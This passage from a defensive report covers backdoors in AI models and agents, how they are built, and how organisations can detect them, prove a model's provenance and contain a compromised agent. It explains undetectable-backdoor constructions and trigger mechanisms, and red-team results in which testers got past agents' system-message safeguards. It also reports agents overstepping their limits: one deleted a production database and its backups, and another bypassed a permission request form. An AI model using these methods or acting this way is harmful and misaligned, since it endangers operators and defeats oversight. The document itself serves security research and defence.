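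Further training might leave the checker untouched, because in most natural designs the checker has no effect on the output for ordinary data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a way to protect a whole network from further training, by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the output. In the three-copy network, changing one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so training changes nothing. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that it learned nothing, so the checker alone is the more realistic threat.

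*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. According to the paper, checking signatures adds considerable overhead, and the method works only if the tester is limited to black-box access. To use it against an agent, the attacker would also have to get a signed input to the target. A date or a server name could not be the trigger, because neither contains a signature.

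### When the tester can see the weights

The white-box proofs by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cover a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed, and only the output layer learns. In one version, called random Fourier features, each hidden neuron computes:

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The model multiplies each neuron's value by a learned weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total.

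The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and chooses every g so that g · s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. This reverses the sign of every neuron, so one with a value of 0.8 now gives about −0.8. The total therefore changes sign too, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

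The altered weights look random, and telling them apart from unaltered ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that checked the data and every training step could still miss the backdoor unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

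A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random measurements. Eggen and colleagues point out that its guarantee is weaker, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible.

The Fourier backdoor also has a practical flaw, because its key gives the owner no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds.

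### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues fix this flaw with a different kind of backdoor for deeper networks. The attacker holds a secret list of numbers, z, and can add it to any input x while barely changing the model's output. The attacker could then make a system treat two quite different images as nearly the same.

An honestly trained network of this type also has such pairs of inputs, so even unlimited computing power can't reliably identify a backdoored model. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing the input 100-fold gives a bound of about 0.1, so a test could still have a small advantage. Finding the pairs is infeasible without the secret, and the attacker's advantage over everyone else in finding them grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

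The proof requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, since training normally changes all their layers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ordinary pretrained image classifiers. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and hides it under random noise. It succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the tests. Accuracy on normal images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

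Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training does not produce such a noisy model. The objection matters in practice because the proof does not rule out a test that detects the noise itself. Few honest publishers would have a reason to add noise, so a buyer could reject any model that contained it.

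Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens a direction that the classifier already uses to separate two classes, such as ships and trucks. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change. They also call the loss of accuracy negligible, although accuracy fell from 93% to 84% in one of their tests. The trigger often worked on unaltered models too. For one pair of tissue types, it succeeded 96% of the time without the backdoor and 100% with it.

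### Constructions for language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to obfuscated models. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. For language models, the paper also uses steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so an attacker could avoid sending a suspicious string of random characters.

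Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a model that has no backdoor but is obfuscated in the same way. A company that accepted only unobfuscated models would avoid the situation the proof describes.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built backdoors for transformers, the design behind today's language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient search can find an input that activates it, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, the construction writes cryptographic functions into the model as compiled modules, whose weights are translated from a program instead of trained. It does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

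An inspector might therefore spot the modules without being able to activate them, and finding them would be enough reason to reject the model. To threaten a company's agent, an attacker would have to blend such modules into a trained model and make them produce a working command.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The probes in the previous section try to catch a trigger as it takes effect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using a game:

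1. The attacker chooses a clean yes-or-no classifier and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. The game picks a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input, or the backdoored one with its trigger, and must say which.

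One winning strategy is to train new classifiers on random inputs labelled by the suspect model. Each training sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no altered inputs. The new classifiers vote on the input being checked, and the defender raises an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

The samples also have to be large enough to learn from. The size needed depends on the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which this type of classifier can assign every possible combination of answers. A sample needs many more than d examples to train the classifier well, but fewer than about 1/(5ε) to avoid the altered inputs. Both are possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, so if d is a million, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a million for this defence to work. With unlimited computing power, the defender's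 best chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch with this defence because the samples are less likely to include altered inputs.

A defender with limited computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn that type of classifier. A faster check works for small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. The defender counts the yes-or-no tests the tree applied to an input before reaching its output. Only about one input in a million follows any given path of 20 tests, so an input that follows such a path is suspicious.

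Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of practical size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so the proof also rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network. It does not show that networks produced by ordinary training are that hard to defend.

The positive results assume a random trigger, which is the biggest obstacle to applying them to agents. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues say defence would be impossible in their game if the attacker could choose the trigger.

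### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last digit, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 3 + 4. The defender picks a random number, say 8, and asks the program for 3 + 8, which gives 1, and 4 − 8, which gives 6. The defender then asks for 1 + 6 and gets 7, the right answer, without asking for 3 + 4. Some random numbers will lead to other errors, so the defender repeats the process with new ones and takes the most common answer.

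The same idea works for a model that estimates a quantity, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the original input, runs the model on both, and extends the line between the two outputs to estimate the answer at the original input. Each point individually looks like a typical input, and a model that passed ordinary testing must be accurate on most typical inputs. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

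This method needs only black-box access, but it magnifies ordinary errors. With n input numbers, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender can accept. A model that estimates house prices from 100 numbers would have to be accurate to within $1 on most houses to guarantee a result within $2,000. An improved version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true answers is harmless. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification can reach about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants.

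Another method produces an entire clean model when the true answers depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs. All these results depend on assumptions about the true answers, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

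Nobody knows a comparable rule for agents. Averaging the commands for other randomly chosen tasks can't produce the correct command for repairing a server.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a simpler defence that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that is activated by a larger change.

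### Whether detection is hopeless

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build certain classifier backdoors that pass every efficient test of a given kind. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions is too broad if it means that scanning is pointless, because they do not prove that the backdoors people actually plant are this hard to detect. They suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoning can leave statistical traces. The scanners in the previous section found many poisoned and edited models for similar reasons.

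Another impossibility result leaves more room for detection. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work against every possible attack unless the set of possible training examples is very small. By their formula, even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a universal detector with a 10% error rate would need a training set of around 10¹¹⁸ images, if clean and poisoned data can overlap by half. But one detector might catch an attack that defeats another, and Pichler and colleagues state that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

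High detection rates on known attacks don't rule out a backdoor built to evade detection. Most of those attacks weren't designed to defeat the detector, and Choudhary and colleagues have shown that three established detectors do poorly against one designed to leave no usable trace. No scan can therefore certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors.

The proofs also leave defenders some options that don't depend on scanning. White-box undetectability assumes that the tester has no trusted original. If one exists, comparing the two files will reveal any edit, however well disguised. The proofs concern what a tester can learn before the trigger appears. An agent still has to issue a command to carry out its payload, and the harness can check or block that command even if nobody could have found the backdoor beforehand.

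## Proving where a model came from

A company can look for evidence that nobody added a backdoor to a model, instead of searching the model for one. That evidence is the model's provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and what people did to it.

### From dataset to running agent

A model changes hands several times before an agent uses it, and someone could tamper with it at each handover. The table combines advice from two sources. Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on security inside the developer's organization. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also covers publication and use.

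| Handover | What the sender can record | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier to developer | Source, date and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it | The files match the record and come from an approved source |
| Data team to training team | Every filter and change applied to the data | The training run uses exactly that dataset |
| Training team to release team | A signature on the checkpoint, made as soon as training ends | The model awaiting release is the one that people tested |
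| Developer to hub | A signed list of all the files | Nobody has changed or added a file |
| Hub to repackager | The developer's original signature | The repackager is starting from the real model |
| Repackager to company | The original model, tools and settings used | Repeating the conversion gives the same file |
| Company's storage to running agent | The approved model and system message | The agent is running those versions |

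CoSAI recommends signing a model both after training and at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also recommends checking the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. The system message needs protection too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could replace it with one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

### How hashes and signatures work

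A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Even a tiny change to the input produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a downloaded model has the same hash as the developer's original, the two files are identical.

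However, an intruder who replaces a model on a hub might also replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature lets a company detect this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. The company then computes the hash of its own download and compares it with the signed one. The hashes will differ if the intruder changed only the model, and the signature check will fail if the intruder also changed the hash, because only the developer has the private key needed to sign a new one.

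A model usually consists of several files, so the developer signs a list of their hashes, called a manifest. The manifest can cover the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. It would therefore expose the template attack by Fogel and colleagues if the attacker had altered a file the developer had signed.

The company also has to get the right public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows customers how to download a model, its signature and the certificate containing the key, all from NVIDIA's NGC service. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three, but a customer who already had the certificate from another source would notice the change.

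Private keys can leak, and whoever has a stolen key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by using certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes the service's public log of signing events, which developers can check for signatures made in their name without permission.

### How widely developers sign models

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025. NVIDIA had been using it since March for all its own models in the NGC catalogue. By July, OpenSSF and its partners had also built the standard into Google's Kaggle hub, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

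NVIDIA's experience shows that a large publisher can sign models routinely, but Fogel and colleagues report that open-weight models still largely lack provenance guarantees for parts such as the chat template. Signatures protect only the customers who check them, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

### Inventories of AI components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. An AI version adds models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such an inventory should contain. The list includes the model's producer, hash and training properties, any earlier model it came from, and a signature by whoever compiled the inventory. If someone other than the producer compiled it, the signature doesn't show that the producer agrees with the contents.

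An inventory helps most after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with a good inventory can quickly find which of its agents use models trained on it. The inventory doesn't show whether a component is safe.

Public information is often too thin to complete an AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and only 39% of the inventories named any datasets. Some of the gaps may come from the tool used to generate the inventories, since nearly every model got the same score for metadata. The study also doesn't show how many publishers supply an inventory themselves.

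Use of AI inventories appears to be low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that wide adoption still needs progress from both buyers and suppliers. VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* cites a June 2025 survey by the vendor Lineaje in which 48% of security professionals said their organisations were falling behind on requirements for ordinary software inventories. VentureBeat adds that adoption of AI inventories is much lower, but gives no figure.

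### Build records and compressed copies

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for recording how someone built a piece of software. At its first build level, the producer supplies a record of the process and inputs. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also prevents builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. A company could apply the same approach when it quantizes a model, because quantization also turns known inputs into a new file.

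There seem to be no public figures on how many model publishers use SLSA, but the records for compressed models are poor. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization exactly. Nineteen gave the software version, but none gave the full build environment, including the processor type and compiler settings.

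These details matter because quantization involves rounding. The software stores weights in small blocks and searches for the scale that gives each block the least error. Some builds round once after multiplying and adding, while others round after each operation. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the software picks, and therefore the numbers it stores. As a result, two honest people can start with the same model and produce files with different hashes.

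Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards, and seven on a standard x86 computer when they also matched the rounding behaviour and the precision used for each part of the model. A single compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. Better records could therefore make many compressed models verifiable with little extra work. In ordinary software, a decade of work has made over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, reproducible in continuous tests.

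Without an exact match, tampering can be mistaken for legitimate differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could shift up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step without the changes standing out. A more targeted edit evaded their statistical test altogether. A signature on the compressed file doesn't solve this, because a dishonest repackager can sign a backdoored file.

An exact match does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can design a full-precision model whose bad behaviour appears only after quantization. Anyone who repeats the conversion honestly will reproduce the same file, including the backdoor.

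### Comparing a model with its declared base

If a publisher claims to have left a full-precision model unchanged, comparing hashes is enough. A fine-tuned model will have a different hash from the original, so the company has to look at what changed. One way is to calculate the relative change in each neuron:

rₙ = ‖w′ₙ − wₙ‖ / ‖wₙ‖

Here wₙ is the vector of weights for neuron n in the original model, w′ₙ is the corresponding vector in the new model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If fine-tuning changes most of a layer's 12,000 neurons by about 1% but seven of them by more than 100%, those seven deserve a closer look.

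*Lazare, veni foras* recommends this kind of comparison to model hubs because ordinary fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while its own attack changes a few vectors heavily. The recommendation is based on how the attack works, as the detection tests described earlier did not use an original for comparison.

The method is much weaker against a backdoor planted through poisoned fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on poisoned data can change weights as broadly as fine-tuning on clean data does, so the backdoor may not stand out as a small group of altered neurons. An attacker who edits weights directly could also try to spread the change over more neurons.

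Comparison also requires a trusted original. If the base model already had a backdoor, a copy can match it exactly and still be dangerous. A developer's first release has no earlier version to compare with. A publisher may name the wrong base model or merge several models without saying which ones.

### Checking the model that is running

A company might verify a file in storage and then run a different one. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that has its own signing key. Before the agent starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and model and signs it. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating these checks while the model is in use.

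Attestation shows which model is running, but the customer still needs a reason to trust that model. Attestation is also cumbersome when models change often. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current methods have to measure the whole model again after even a small update.

It is unclear how many companies attest their running models. Sharif states in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026 that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version and its training data. Signing every output this way is more demanding than checking the model once at startup, and the draft is one person's proposal for a new standard. Erfan and colleagues mention several research systems that use secure hardware to record how a model was trained, so that idea is at least past the design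 stage.

### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A model that was poisoned before it was signed still passes the check with its backdoor intact. Google (2025) promises protection only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Even then, an honest developer using perfectly secure computers can produce a backdoored model by training on poisoned public web pages.

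In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update itself, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. CoSAI incorrectly cites the attack as a case of a leaked signing key.

A dishonest insider may also have permission to use the signing key. Sigstore's public log could help the developer notice an unauthorised release, but not a backdoor in a model it meant to release. Signing therefore depends on the developer having good internal security.

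### Security inside the developer

Banerjee and Aarne recommend restricting who can change weights and datasets, and requiring more than one person to approve dataset changes and new deployments. An insider would then need to recruit or deceive a colleague. The second person can't judge a model by reading its weights, so someone independent should also confirm that its hash matches that of the version that passed testing.

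Logs should record who approved each change, what tests they ran and how they expected the model to behave. To stop an intruder from deleting the evidence, the developer can keep logs on storage that allows new entries but no edits. The developer can also include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes, which an auditor can detect by comparing the log with a copy held elsewhere.

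Training is harder to protect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to check. The developer could save every version, but for a 16-gigabyte model trained over 100,000 steps, that would take 1.6 petabytes, plus the other data an auditor would need. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly.

The filters that screen training data are also a target. A developer can test them by planting samples they should catch. If the filters suddenly start missing these samples, someone may have tampered with them. The developer can also divide the work so that no single employee understands every filter. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few people who do know the whole system.

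They also call for stronger insider-threat programmes, which typically combine staff vetting with monitoring for unusual access. These programmes need to cover senior executives too. Many of these measures slow researchers down, so companies are reluctant to adopt them.

### How far protection against theft helps

RAND's framework for securing model weights focuses on preventing theft, and Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for tampering. Some precautions against theft also help prevent tampering, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and watching for malicious insiders. Preventing theft also keeps attackers from getting a private copy they could use to prepare an edit.

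Other defences against theft do little to stop tampering. Limits on outgoing data can help against theft because a thief has to move a very large file, but someone planting a Lazarus backdoor only has to change a few neurons in a file that is already there. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but it doesn't stop an employee who is allowed to modify the weights from tampering with them. A developer therefore has to control write access separately from read access, and regularly check stored models against their signed hashes.

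Tampering also threatens things that aren't secret. For example, someone who changed the developer's copy of a public dataset could plant a backdoor in the next model.

### What to ask the supplier of a closed model

A customer who uses a model through an API can't compute its hash or compare its weights with an earlier version. The customer can still ask the supplier to show:

- a signed inventory that names the base model, the main sources of training data and every later modification
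- evidence that the model answering requests is the one that passed testing, either through hardware attestation or from an independent auditor with access to the weights
- who can change the weights and training data, how many people must approve a change, and whether outsiders have tested those controls
- advance notice of model updates, with a new inventory for each version

A hash alone is of little use to this customer, who has no file to compare it with. It becomes useful if an auditor publishes the hash of the model it examined and attestation shows the same hash on the supplier's machines.

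Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy from several developers, so that staff can use one model to check another's work. This would help if an insider had compromised only one developer, but it would help less if both models had been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

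## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Scans can miss a backdoor, and a correctly signed model can contain one, so an organisation that uses agents has to plan for a backdoor that nobody has found. The damage from such a backdoor depends mainly on what the agent can access, which the organisation can control.

Government advice is similar. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

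Read strictly, that would rule out the maintenance agent in the invented intrusion described earlier. The agent is a good test of the controls below. It had administrator rights on 40 servers used for defence work, and when it read a certain server name, its backdoor made it download and run a script that stole credentials.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA has a red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them. Over six months it assessed a range of agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the agents it could exploit typically had the same four weaknesses:

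- People could use an agent without having permission to use the credentials it held.
- The agent's tools could run any code.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read passwords and keys in plain text.

The most common safeguard the testers encountered was a system message telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past both. Agents regularly complied when a tester claimed to be debugging or to be an administrator, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers a remote connection to its machine.

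NVIDIA concludes that the main controls must be outside the model, in places such as the operating system and the network. The case is even stronger for a backdoored model, which may break a written rule whenever the trigger appears. A firewall blocks a connection regardless of why the model attempted it.

NVIDIA's first recommendation, restricting who can talk to an agent, helps less against backdoors. It would keep out an attacker who has to type the trigger, but the maintenance agent reads its trigger from the contractor's own server.

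### A separate identity for each agent

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, says that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Nobody can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's and which were the person's, as with the invoice agent that used the clerk's login. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* calls this an accountability gap.

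The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a registry. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This blocks impostors, but it doesn't stop the maintenance agent, which is genuine and uses its own keys. A separate identity still lets the security team see exactly what that agent did and shut off its access without disrupting anyone else's.

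NIST is still working out how organisations should identify AI agents and control their access. In February 2026, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, invited public comment on this. NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten design principles in October. Under these principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans to publish a practice guide with example systems.

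### Least privilege

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, limits what a backdoored agent can do once triggered. The joint guidance describes an update agent that can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

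Something similar happened by accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. In May 2026, an agent there ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

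The maintenance agent doesn't need a general command line. A small fixed program on each server could accept just two requests, to install an approved update or to restart a named service. The agent would decide which request to make, and the program would reject the backdoor's command to download and run a script.

Restricting an agent to a list of permitted commands does not reliably stop it from running an attacker's code. NVIDIA warns that ordinary development commands, such as those that install a package or run tests, can run such code. An agent that can only write files may also get code to run by changing a settings file that another program later executes. NVIDIA therefore recommends letting the agent write only to a folder from which nothing can run.

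The main objection to limiting an agent's access is that broad access makes agents useful. Developers give agents a command line because it handles many tasks without a separate tool for each, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to fix an unfamiliar fault. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable, but leave the question open.

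One safeguard is to grant an agent access for each task and then withdraw it. MeriTalk reported that John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT called this "zero persistent anything" at an industry event. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes how it could work for an employee who wants to view a dashboard. The system records the agent, the employee's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission works once and expires if unused. The author had seen a test agent skip the request form and go straight to the system that grants permissions, without being told to.

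The joint guidance also suggests starting with narrow access and widening it as the organisation gains experience. This works well for ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up early. It protects less against a backdoor, because an agent can behave perfectly for a year and be given wider access before its trigger appears.

### Credentials the model cannot read

A stolen credential lets an intruder return after the agent has stopped, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed. The defence is to use short-lived credentials and keep them where the model can't read them.

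A model can use an account without seeing the password. It can write a request that leaves out the credential, and a separate program can fetch the credential from a secure store, attach it and send the request. NVIDIA recommends keeping credentials out of both the model's input and the environment where its commands run. Its testers found access tokens in code repositories, command histories, settings files and environment variables (values that a system makes available to the programs it runs).

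A token that expires after 15 minutes won't work for an attacker who tries it three days later, but a script can still use it within those 15 minutes. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes copied tokens useless by requiring a program to also prove that it holds a matching private key.

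In the hypothetical intrusion, fixing the agent's own credentials wouldn't be enough because the script also collected long-lived keys for other services. The contractor would have to replace those keys too, which is a much bigger job than securing one agent.

### Isolation and blocked connections

Isolation means running the agent's commands in a closed environment that contains only the files a task needs. If the agent runs a malicious script there, the script can't read files elsewhere or move to other machines. The organisation can also delete the environment after each task, which removes anything the script left behind.

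This suits a coding agent, which can work on a copy of the code, but is harder for a maintenance agent, which has to change real servers. The contractor could isolate the maintenance agent on a separate machine and let it contact the servers only through the small fixed program. Any malicious script that ran would then be on a machine that holds none of the servers' passwords.

An organisation can also block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. In the invented intrusion, this would stop the download of the script and the upload of the stolen credentials. The organisation has to enforce the list somewhere the agent can't change it, such as a firewall on another machine.

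NVIDIA's testers found that well-enforced blocking made their attacks slower and less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. NVIDIA doesn't quantify the difference. The blocking also didn't stop secrets from leaking, because the testers could often persuade agents to reveal credentials in the chat window, which the agents were allowed to use.

An attacker may still be able to use a site on the approved list. If the maintenance agent may download from a public package store, an attacker can publish the script there as a package. The contractor could prevent this by keeping its own store of checked packages and letting the agent download only from that. Someone then has to check and add each new update, which delays urgent security fixes.

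### Human approval

An organisation can require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. The joint guidance recommends this for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because a backdoored agent could judge its own command to be harmless.

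People get tired of approving an agent's actions. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one without thinking. NVIDIA warns that developers get into the habit of approving risky actions without reading them.

The number of actions agents take makes them harder to review. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. BeyondTrust sells identity-security products, so it has an interest in the problem. At ten seconds per command, reviewing them all would take about 3,600 hours, or 22 people working full time for those four weeks.

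NIST's post mentions one possible solution, a "flight plan", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance and the agent asks for approval only when it departs from the plan. The maintenance agent could have standing approval for its usual updates, but a download from an unfamiliar address would wait until morning for approval. Some legitimate repairs would also have to wait, so a server might stay down overnight.

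The approval screen should show the exact command and destination, taken from the harness, because a backdoored model could describe a malicious download as a routine update. For risky actions, an article in Biometric Update also recommends asking the approver for something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key or a biometric check.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

Investigators need logs after an attack. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records. A separate system should record each command as the agent issues it. The log should include refused commands, because a blocked download may be the first sign of a backdoor.

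Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments through it. The payments look legitimate in the records because a trusted agent made them. Organisations can also use automated monitoring to flag or pause an agent that behaves unusually, although false alarms may interrupt important work.

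### The controls applied to the maintenance agent

The table shows what each control would do on its own after the server name triggers the backdoor.

| Control | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The log names the agent, and the team can disable its account alone | Records the attack and speeds up the response |
| Least privilege | The agent can request only approved updates and restarts | Stops the attack |
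| Short-lived, hidden credentials | The script runs but finds no keys that will work later | Limits the damage |
| Isolated execution | The script runs away from the servers' files | Limits the damage |
| Blocked connections | The agent can't reach the attacker's address | Stops the download |
| Human approval | The command waits for a reviewer | Stops the attack if the reviewer notices |
| Protected logs | The command stays on record | Records the attack |

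These results assume that the contractor has set up each control correctly. Blocking connections is probably the best place to start, because it defeats this payload without changing how the agent does its job.

Suppose the agent also emails a nightly report, and the payload adds a password from a settings file to that email. Blocking unfamiliar addresses won't stop the email, because the mail server is on the approved list. A reviewer who has given the reports standing approval won't see the change. Isolation helps only if it prevents the agent from reading the file.

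The contractor could have the mail server accept the agent's messages only if they are addressed to two named employees, so an outsider would need access to one of those mailboxes to read them. It could also have a fixed program write the report from a few numbers, so that the report could contain no other text. If neither measure is in place, the password gets out, and the log only helps the contractor work out which password to change.

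Some payloads don't need an outside connection. A backdoored agent could delete the records it maintains, so the organisation needs backups that the agent can't reach. Access controls help least against the subtle flaws that a backdoored coding agent can plant, because the agent needs permission to write code to do its job.

How often agents cause harm is uncertain. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences such as exposed data or financial loss, according to IT Brew. The figure is self-reported, and IT Brew's account doesn't separate attacks from mistakes or show which controls the companies had in place.

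### What to do after finding a backdoor

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but companies that only use agents can apply them too.

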